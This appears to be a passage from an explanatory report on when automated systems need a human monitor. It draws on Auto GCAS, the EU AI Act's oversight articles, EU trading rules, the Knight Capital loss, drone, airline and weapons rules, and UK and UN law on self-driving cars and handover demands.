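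Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, and an Air Force researcher estimated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. The counts of saves leave out any crashes or near misses that the system caused, but they are still strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has little other chance of survival.

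The test team at first let pilots overrule the system at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority. According to an engineer quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, tests then showed that an override lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, and the team concluded that total override would mean less protection. The system in service does have an override, and pilots can also switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the system too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

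A person watching from outside can occasionally do the job of an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 without the system fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet after its pilot passed out. Pilots flying nearby radioed him repeatedly until he woke and pulled up, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports. The following month Taiwan lost another F-16 and its pilot. A former instructor cautioned against blaming that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, which would not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed. A radio call helps only if the pilot wakes in time, and more air forces are choosing automatic recovery. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on those aircraft, and Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports an Israeli contract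 in December 2026 for a system that takes over in the same way.

### Keeping a monitor when the numbers are close

In both aviation cases the automatic system was clearly better in the last seconds. But often the two totals are close and the estimates are uncertain. In those cases, some arguments that the calculation leaves out support keeping a monitor.

Nobody can list every failure. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the improved car has 0.1 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours, and a 20 percent chance that it has 1 because the assessors missed something. The expected rate is then 0.28, which is about the break-even point. Even a modest doubt about the failure rate can therefore justify a monitor, at least until the owner has better evidence. A monitor can also report strange behaviour that the engineers never thought to look for.

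However, a monitor may be worse at handling unforeseen failures, having had no training for them. If the chance of acting in time is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the break-even rate doubles to 0.56. An assessor who raises the estimated failure rate to allow for unforeseen failures should also lower the monitor's estimated chance of acting in time.

Another argument for a monitor is accountability. If a system injures someone, the victim and the public want to know who is answerable, and a monitor gives them a named person. But that may be the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The blame falls on the operator instead of the system and the people who designed and ran it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

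Elish's main example of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, is Three Mile Island, where early news coverage blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they had acted on misleading instruments, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite repeated trouble with the part that clogged. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the test driver but not Uber, although the driver had more chance to prevent the accident than the term suggests.

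The official report on the Überlingen collision spread the blame more widely. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, it criticised the Swiss air traffic company most. But in 2004 a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller.

A company can make someone accountable for a system without having them monitor it. It can name the manager who approved the system and give that person the power to withdraw it. This puts responsibility on somebody who could have changed the design, whereas a monitor can often act only in the last few seconds before the harm.

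A third argument is that the public may refuse to accept a system with nobody watching it. If people would ride driverless trains only with an attendant aboard, and those trains are safer than cars, an attendant who prevents no train accidents could still save lives. But passengers may agree to ride because they believe the attendant protects them. If the attendant cannot, their consent is based on a false assurance, and it would be more honest to tell them what the attendant can do. Acceptance may also grow without an attendant, since Inagaki and Moray (1999) found that people had more trust in automation with decision-making authority when it was more reliable.

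Uncertainty about failures seems the strongest of the three arguments, because it concerns the harm itself and assessors can test it. Accountability and consent matter too, but other measures usually provide them better than a monitor who cannot help.

### Choosing the protection

Before making a decision, assessors need to settle how much harm is acceptable, because the calculation only compares a system with a monitor to the same system without one. In the first example, the monitor prevents 3.7 accidents, but the remaining 6.3 may still be too many.

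Assessors should apply the table to each failure on the list for the stated operating conditions.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor needed | The failure is silent, a watching person has time to act, and the monitor prevents more harm than they cause | A car that may not recognise roadworks |
| Receptive user enough | The system reliably detects the problem and gives a signal early enough, but needs a person to deal with it | A ship whose engine alarm leaves 30 minutes for repairs |
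| Automatic protection needed | The failure does harm before any person could act | A car that may miss a ladder 90 metres ahead at 30 metres per second |
| No live human role needed | The system deals with the failure itself, or the remaining harm is acceptable without a person | An airport shuttle on a closed track |
| Do not deploy | The harm would remain unacceptable with every available form of protection | The same car at the same speed, without automatic braking that can detect the ladder |

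A system may need more than one kind of protection, as the car does for the ladder and the roadworks, and a monitor could also respond to any alerts. If the harm is acceptable without a monitor but one would reduce it further, the decision depends on cost. Showing that a system fails rarely enough to run without anyone ready to intervene takes a lot of evidence.

A decision not to deploy applies only to the conditions the assessors considered. At half the speed, a driver would have time to respond to the ladder, so having the driver monitor the system might be enough if they watch often enough to keep the harm acceptable.

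## Legal duties to provide a monitor in high-risk AI, trading, aviation and weapons

The law may require a monitor even when an assessor finds that a system would be safe without one. A company can also comply by assigning a person who could never act in time. The rules for AI, trading, aircraft and weapons differ on whether somebody must watch, how fast that person must be able to act, and who is held responsible for a failure. Britain's nuclear inspectors use a figure of 30 minutes for the time an operator should have, but few other regulators set a figure.

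### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or helping to control a gas supply. Annex I covers AI in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws and does not cover military systems.

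The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The provider must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
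- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities cover the stages of intervention, from noticing a failure to acting on it, but Article 14 does not limit how long the stages may take or require anyone to watch continuously. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the provider has to judge whether a system needs a monitor, a receptive user or somebody who checks the results later.

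A daily review may be commensurate for software that ranks job applicants, because a recruiter can still reinstate a rejected candidate the next morning. If software that sets the pressure in a gas network can damage pipes within two minutes through a wrong setting, a daily review is useless, and so is an engineer who needs ten minutes to reach the controls. The same legal wording applies to both products, but it does not settle how many systems one person may oversee or how a provider should show that this person would act in time. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic paper, offers criteria for matching oversight to risk. A provider could also apply the time condition to each failure.

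Two of the five abilities may achieve less than they seem to. A stop button protects people only if stopping is safe, and cutting off a town's gas on a winter night may not be safe. An overseer who knows about automation bias can still show it, because people judge their own awareness poorly.

Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

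The provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) share the duty of oversight. The provider builds oversight measures into the product, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think following those instructions may create a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

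This arrangement can leave a gap because the provider knows how quickly the software can do harm, while the deployer knows how many screens each employee watches and how long the shifts are. If the provider's instructions call for monitoring but omit how quickly harm can occur, the deployer cannot tell whether one tired person on a night shift is enough. Both articles at least place their duties on the two organisations rather than on the employee at the screen.

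Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

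### Trading algorithms in the European Union

According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), AI that trades shares is not currently on the Act's high-risk list. An older law already covers trading algorithms and is more specific about time than the Act.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to "monitor in real time all algorithmic trading activity" while it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them must do this monitoring. Risk control staff have less reason than the trader to let a profitable but erratic algorithm keep running.

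The regulation's time limit applies to the monitoring software, which must produce alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event". The firm must then be able to take remedial action "as soon as possible", and its staff must respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no specific deadline for either. A firm could therefore meet the five-second limit and still lose a lot of money while its staff work out what the alert means.

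The regulation also requires the firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and its financial regulator, the FCA, publishes the text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Cancelling orders does not reverse trades already made, and an algorithm that is still running can send new orders a moment later, so the firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

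### What happened at Knight Capital

The 2012 fault at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows how much can go wrong while people look for the cause. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in detail.

Knight used an automatic router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped this function once a customer's order was filled, and had never retested the function. When the market opened on August 1, a new type of order switched the old function on, and the server kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

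In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars and lost more than $460 million on them.

The next table shows roughly what Knight would have lost if somebody had stopped the router sooner. The figures rest on the simplifying assumption that trades and losses built up at a steady rate.

| Time until the router stops | Trades made | Approximate loss |
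|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |

On these figures, a person who disconnected the router after five minutes would have prevented nearly 90 percent of the loss. Knight's staff had time to intervene, since five minutes is much longer than the few seconds in which drivers take over a car. Senior employees also noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened.

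Knight's staff did not understand what they were seeing. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the firm's limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to trace the new ones. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router, starting nearly an hour and a half earlier. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

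The staff's intervention then made the problem worse, as happened at Three Mile Island. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when its technical staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair it instead.

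A better-prepared monitor could have limited the damage but not prevented it, since losses would have reached around $10 million even with a response within one minute. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. A connected limit could have stopped the router automatically within about a second, because the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A cheaper and even earlier protection would have been to have a second technician check the installation, which the SEC noted could have found the missed server.

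The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty for breaking a US rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The order was against the firm, not the technician who missed a server. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The EU's regulation combines monitoring with the kind of automatic limit that Knight lacked. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price, and must cap the number of messages they send. Another control counts how often a trading strategy has repeated itself and, at a set number, switches the system off until a designated employee switches it back on. Because trading has already stopped by then, it does little harm if the employee takes time to decide carefully.

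ESMA's non-binding briefing advises that traders should not be able to override the compulsory limits, which it calls "hard blocks". Firms may add "soft blocks" at lower thresholds, but these do not count as compulsory limits because they warn the trader and the monitoring staff but let the trader continue. ESMA wrote the guidance after a 2024 review found that most firms had built such controls into their trading but did not always run them robustly.

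Real-time monitoring remains useful for errors that stay inside every limit, such as an algorithm that slowly buys the wrong share all morning. The regulation also requires firms to test their systems each year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, which could reveal a monitoring tool that cannot keep up with trading, as happened at Knight. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. ESMA advises such firms to keep the "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" trading without the supplier's consent.

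### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Current US rules for commercial drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The think tank CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this seriously limits drone use after a disaster, when the area that needs inspecting may stretch for dozens of miles.

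In August 2025 the FAA proposed a second set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A company flying under them would have to appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA describes as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft" (quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*). The supervisor would also have to make sure staff are adequately trained, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

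The operations supervisor is accountable for a whole fleet. The flight coordinator, a second role in the proposal, oversees flights in progress and is closer to a monitor. But a coordinator may have little time to prevent a collision. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second and a light aircraft flying at 55 metres per second approach each other from 2 kilometres apart, they meet in 25 seconds. A coordinator responsible for several drones could spend much of that time finding out which one is in danger, so the drone needs to detect and avoid the aircraft by itself.

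Drones can do this more easily if other aircraft broadcast their positions. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that, under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would sometimes have to give way to drones, except near airports and in the busiest airspace. This would move part of the monitoring to their pilots, who may find a small drone very hard to see. The US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

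Part 108 is not yet law. In early December 2026 the White House was still reviewing the final version, as it had been since July 10, and the FAA had until December 7 to issue it. The final rule will probably keep the supervisor's role. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official said in July the rule would be very close to what was already public.

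### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can check the other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two arrangements that would reduce this cross-checking. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard.

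The Dutch aerospace centre NLR carried out the research and concluded, in findings published in June 2025, that an equal level of safety with one pilot resting "can currently not be demonstrated" (African Pilot, *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists risks that present cockpits do not reduce enough, including pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

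A resting pilot is a receptive user, able to respond to an alarm but not monitoring the flight. If the pilot at the controls falls asleep or has a stroke, the aircraft may still be working normally and give no alarm. A second pilot at the controls could notice, but a resting one would not be alerted. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits to have systems that track the pilot's health before it reconsiders single-pilot operations. Such a system could raise an alarm when the pilot at the controls is incapacitated.

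The resting pilot would still have to wake up. Part of a separate report from the project, EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, covers the grogginess that follows sleep. Drivers in simulators needed a minute or more to recover after a nap, and a pilot woken in an emergency has a harder task than most drivers.

EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* found that nobody can yet show that one pilot is as safe as two, which is a weaker finding than that one pilot is dangerous. The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the contractor's and not necessarily the agency's. EASA has nevertheless paused its work on new rules, so airlines must keep two pilots at the controls. In aviation, whoever wants to remove a monitor has to prove that flying will be as safe without one. The AI Act does not presume that a monitor is needed and leaves the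 provider to work out whether one is.

### Weapons that an operator supervises

US Department of Defense policy, set out in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, and "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "commensurate" is in the AI Act.

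The directive is more precise about operator-supervised weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches. The operator must be able to intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which states the time condition without giving a number. A weapon that can do unacceptable damage faster than its operator can react does not meet the definition, however alert the operator is.

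Defence against incoming missiles comes close to that limit. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. At three times that speed it takes 17 seconds. The defending ship has to fire well before the missile arrives, so the operator may have only a few seconds to judge whether the object on the screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft. Several missiles may also arrive together.

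The directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons but exempts some supervised ones, including systems that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target objects and not people. There are good reasons for this, since an incoming missile is a fairly distinctive target and waiting for a person to approve each shot may be fatal. But the exemption also relies on the operator's power to intervene, and these attacks leave the operator the least time to do so.

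A human decision is more useful earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode, for how long, and with which friendly aircraft nearby. Under the directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon are responsible for using it with appropriate care and within the law of war.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting international rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia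 and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that any one of the 128 member countries can block a decision, which makes a weak agreement more likely.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asked the conference to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, the area and the length of time a weapon stays active, and an effective way to switch it off, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026). The Red Cross also pointed out that a soldier can surrender within seconds, and that recognising this may require understanding a gesture. An operator supervising from a distance could easily miss it. Limits on area and duration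 restrict the harm even when the operator has no time to intervene, as a lower speed limit does for a self-driving car.

The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Time allowed | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A high-risk system, with oversight that depends on the risk | No figure | Provider for the design, deployer for the staff and use |
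| EU trading regulation | An algorithm sending orders to a market | 5 seconds for the alert, no figure for the person | The investment firm |
| US drone rules, Part 108 (proposed) | Flight beyond the pilot's sight | No reaction time for the supervisor | The operating company, through its supervisor |
| European airline rules | Any airline flight, which needs two pilots | No figure | The captain and the airline |
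| US Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that attacks by itself under supervision | Before "unacceptable levels of damage" | Those who authorise, direct or operate it |

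## Where the law separates cars that need watching from cars that do not

Trading firms and airlines have to keep someone watching, but road law also has to decide when a driver may stop watching. Britain draws the line with the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A car passes if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and the feature can do this safely and legally.

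A car travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Watching counts as monitoring only if its purpose is immediate intervention. A test driver with a foot near the brake is therefore monitoring the car, but a passenger enjoying the view is not, and neither is a dispatcher who follows a taxi on a map to tell a customer when it will arrive.

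"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a car can pass the test even though it will sometimes crash. A car that is acceptably safe on its own passes even if an attentive monitor would make it safer.

The test for autonomous travel concerns what the car is capable of, although section 1 is worded in terms of whether anyone is monitoring the car. Read literally, that wording would mean that a car is not travelling autonomously while its owner watches the road, ready to take the wheel. A British law of 2018 referred instead to whether the car needed monitoring, and the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains autonomous travel as travel without the need for a monitor. A prototype that has only ever run with a test driver could therefore pass if its maker shows that it does not need one.

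The government must judge each car against the places and conditions in which it will drive itself, and each authorisation must name those places and conditions. A car could pass for city streets but not for motorways, which is roughly the position of Waymo's taxis in California.

According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a driver must always monitor the driving if none of the car's features meets the test. A business commits an offence under the Act if its marketing of a feature that fails the test could persuade drivers they need not pay attention. Under a European text on driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, assistance likewise never replaces the driver, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage.

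### Why the line falls at monitoring

The Act grew out of the 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Many people they consulted wanted a clear line between features that need attention and features that do not. They pointed to the "problem of passivity", which is that people struggle to watch a task they are not doing. The Law Commissions concluded that the law should not demand a kind of attention that people cannot give.

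The Law Commissions accepted that the technology has no sharp boundary, since a very good assistance feature can look much like a self-driving one, but they thought one was needed to assign responsibility. If a carmaker tells the person in the driving seat that they may look away, nobody can fairly blame that person for failing to notice a hazard. The Law Commissions wrote that people either pay attention or do not, but the studies of drivers suggest that attention fades over weeks and returns briefly at each reminder. That seems to strengthen the case for a clear rule, because a driver whose attention comes and goes is a poor judge of how much attention a car needs.

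A driving feature that is almost safe enough to work without a monitor may be the most dangerous kind. The Law Commissions quote two safety researchers, Koopman and Osyk, on systems that fail often enough to raise the risk but too rarely to keep a supervisor alert. There was also a commercial argument that carmakers would have more reason to build cars that are safe without a monitor if those were the only cars that let their owners do other things during the drive.

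The Law Commissions decided that a self-driving feature must not depend on a person to monitor the road, the condition of the car or the way it drives. Their test falls between SAE Levels 3 and 4. It is stricter than Level 3, which relies on the user to notice some evident faults, but unlike Level 4 it allows a manufacturer's safety case to rely on a person taking over when the car issues a request.

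A car that issues a transition demand has detected the problem itself. Most of those consulted agreed that a car could depend on a receptive user in this way and still count as self-driving. Those who disagreed mostly worried about a user who never responds. The Law Commissions addressed this by setting conditions on the demand and on what the car does afterwards.

#### A monitor outside the car

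The Law Commissions changed their position on whether a car can count as self-driving while a remote employee watches its movements on a screen. They first proposed that it could, though they agreed from the start that a person who steers and brakes remotely is driving. A significant minority objected that the proposal made no sense, because the car would not have counted as self-driving if the same person had done the same watching from the driving seat.

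Several developers explained that their remote staff would not work like that. They would wait for an alert, then help with a decision, such as whether the car could safely mount the pavement at low speed to let an ambulance through. The Law Commissions accepted the distinction and recommended one test for monitors inside and outside the car. The Act refers to "an individual", wherever that individual is. Without this rule, a company could have had a car that needs a monitor classed as self-driving by moving the monitor to an office, where a slow network would leave them less time to act.

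### What makes a transition demand valid

Section 7 of the Act requires the government to set conditions for transition demands. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises them in the order that events happen in the car.

The car first has to get the user's attention. Anyone who may legally sit in the driving seat, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand as far as is reasonably practicable. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, which does not stop them from driving an ordinary car, so the Law Commissions recommended signals that use several senses, such as a sound, a light and a vibration. A vibrating seat can alert a deaf driver who is looking away from the dashboard. Under UN Regulation 157, the car's entertainment screen must also switch off when the demand begins.

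The transition period comes next and must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it. The Law Commissions meant this to include time to regain situational awareness. The car must keep driving safely and legally by itself throughout the period, so a car that sounds a chime and immediately stops steering has not issued a valid demand.

The user then takes control, and the car should make sure that this is deliberate. A user might knock the wheel while reaching for a dropped phone, or grab the wheel in alarm before looking at the road. The Law Commissions recommended safeguards against such accidental takeovers, such as ignoring steering movements below a certain force or checking where the user is looking. British insurers favoured an "offer and confirm" procedure, in which the car offers control and the user confirms that they accept it.

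At the end of the period, the car must give a further signal that time is up. If nobody has taken over, it must deal with the situation safely. The meaning of "safely" was one of the most disputed points in the consultation. A substantial minority wanted every self-driving car to be able to leave the traffic before stopping. The Law Commissions thought this would hold cars to a higher standard than human drivers, because some British motorways have no hard shoulder, and that it could delay useful cars for years. They would have accepted a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lights flashing as a minimum, though a regulator could ask for more.

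The Law Commissions described two defences against a failed handover. The user becomes legally responsible for the driving when the handover period ends, and the car can stop itself. Only the stop can help if the user has had a stroke, and even then the stopped car may endanger the traffic behind it. The Law Commissions suggested that road operators could reduce this danger by closing the lane at once, and they wanted makers to disclose how often users were likely to miss a demand to take over.

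These conditions also determine how far ahead a car must recognise a problem. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres during a 10-second transition period. If nobody responds and it slows gently to a stop, losing 2 metres per second every second, it travels another 225 metres, so it must recognise roadworks at least 525 metres ahead. The distance is 825 metres for a 20-second period and 1,125 metres for a 30-second one, which is more than the 900 metres at which the car in the earlier example recognised roadworks. The maker could let the car slow down during the period, give it a map of planned roadworks, or limit its speed.

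### Ten seconds, or no fixed time

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorway-type roads. It gives the user at least 10 seconds to respond, and if the user does not, the car must begin to stop. The Department for Transport calls the 10-second minimum a de facto international benchmark, but other rules are less exact.

| Rule | Length of the transition period |
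|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds |
| UN regulation on automated driving, draft of 2025 | No minimum, but the manufacturer must justify the period in its safety case |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Long enough to prepare to take control and to take it, with any figure left to later rules |
| German Road Traffic Act | A "sufficient time buffer" |
| French Highway Code | A maximum period, which each system's conditions of use must state |

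Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to put their hands on the wheel, but not necessarily to steer steadily again, so whether it is long enough depends on what "taking over" has to include. Some of the people the Law Commissions consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without a far longer warning, while others wanted shorter periods when a pedestrian was in danger. A review for the British government found no single accepted figure. The Law Commissions declined to choose one and left each maker to show that its own period was sufficient.

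There is a good argument for leaving the figure open. A person eating a sandwich on an empty motorway needs less time than one absorbed in a film in heavy traffic. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested calculating the period from the activities the car allows. If there were a single minimum, manufacturers might also design to it even for features that need more time.

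But a fixed minimum is easy to check, and makers would struggle to argue for a lower one. Without one, a maker under pressure to sell a car that recognises roadworks only 400 metres ahead would have a strong reason to find that users need very little time to take over. In comments to the US road safety regulator, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned more generally that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent evaluation. The risk is greater in the United States, where makers certify their own cars, than in countries where an authority must approve a car before it goes on sale.

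An approving authority needs evidence to judge a maker's figure. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the car had asked for intervention or begun to stop by itself, and how far the fleet has driven. If a maker claims that 99.9 percent of users respond within 12 seconds, the authority could soon tell from records of a few thousand real demands whether the claim was badly wrong. A sensible compromise would be to keep 10 seconds as the minimum and make the manufacturer justify whatever figure it chooses, although this might rule out some slow-speed features that need less time.

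### Events that come without a demand

Countries disagree most about what the user should do when something happens and the car has not issued a transition demand, which is an alert telling the user to take over driving. The Law Commissions took the strictest position, that the car must be safe enough even if its user responds only to transition demands.

After a tyre blow-out, SAE International expects a Level 3 user to switch on the hazard lights and pull onto the shoulder. The Law Commissions thought this was too much to expect. Drivers already holding the wheel often panic and wrongly brake hard, and in 2019 incidents involving blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States. A person looking up from a film would probably do worse, so the Commissions thought the car was better placed to respond. The figure shows that people handle blow-outs badly, but it isn't evidence that software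 handles them well.

A burst tyre does alert the user, which supports SAE's position. Someone who is reading will notice the jolt as surely as a chime, whereas they could miss a silent failure. But a transition demand also gives the user several seconds in which the car is still driving safely, and a blow-out does not.

German law relies on a vaguer kind of signal. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and must take over if "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. Bad weather and important road signs were given as examples when the upper house of the German parliament considered the rule. A driver who is reading would probably notice heavy snow on the windscreen, but probably not a road sign, as the Law Commissions pointed out, or the car's failure to obey it. Hindsight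 may also affect a court's judgment, because the court considers what was obvious only after an accident has drawn attention to it.

Emergency vehicles are the hardest case. In France, the user of a Level 3 feature must be able to take over immediately to obey a police officer's order to stop or to let an ambulance pass. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures, and take over without "undue delay". A siren, unlike a road sign, can alert users who are not looking, but a deaf user will not hear it and someone listening to loud music may not either. The Law Commissions also objected to the Australian wording because a person could face serious criminal consequences without knowing beforehand how much delay was undue.

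They objected more broadly to all these duties. A list of events for the user to notice may really be a list of things the car cannot do, and may let a maker blame users for gaps in its software. If the car cannot handle floods or ambulances, it should recognise them and demand that the user take over. Freak events, such as an aircraft landing on the motorway, need not count against it. Britain's motor industry body agreed in principle but asked about a small fire inside the car, which might not affect the driving system. The Law Commissions accepted that the user should deal with a fire, since that is not part of driving.

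The best argument for the other view is that software misses things. Someone in the driving seat of the Waymo car that tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles might have understood what the officers wanted, and it seems wasteful to have a person in the car and ask nothing of them. But whether a car is safe enough to authorise is a separate question from what a user should do if they notice something. A regulator can refuse to count on the user when it assesses the car and still advise users to act on a siren they hear. On the first question, the Law Commissions' position is stronger, because a safety case that depends on someone who is reading to notice a police officer in effect depends on a monitor. And if a siren is loud enough to interrupt someone's reading, the car can detect it with a microphone and issue a demand to the user.

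International rules are moving in that direction. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, explains that a system must have ways to detect and respond to instructions from police and similar officials, including those given with lights or sirens. If a car has a user ready to take over, it may respond by handing control to that user, who then deals with the officer but does not have to notice the instruction first.

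### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. The rules come in two versions because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the parallel version under a separate treaty, to which the United States belongs. Each country in that treaty is expected to begin putting all or part of a global regulation into its own law, and to give notice if it decides it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

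Neither version covers assistance features, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* notes, so cars that need a monitor remain under other rules. The rules sort the remaining features into two classes, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, describes:

- **ADSF-1** features need a fallback user, who must take control when the system asks. A motorway feature that hands back the driving at the exit would be one.
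- **ADSF-2** features work without a fallback user, as in a driverless taxi.

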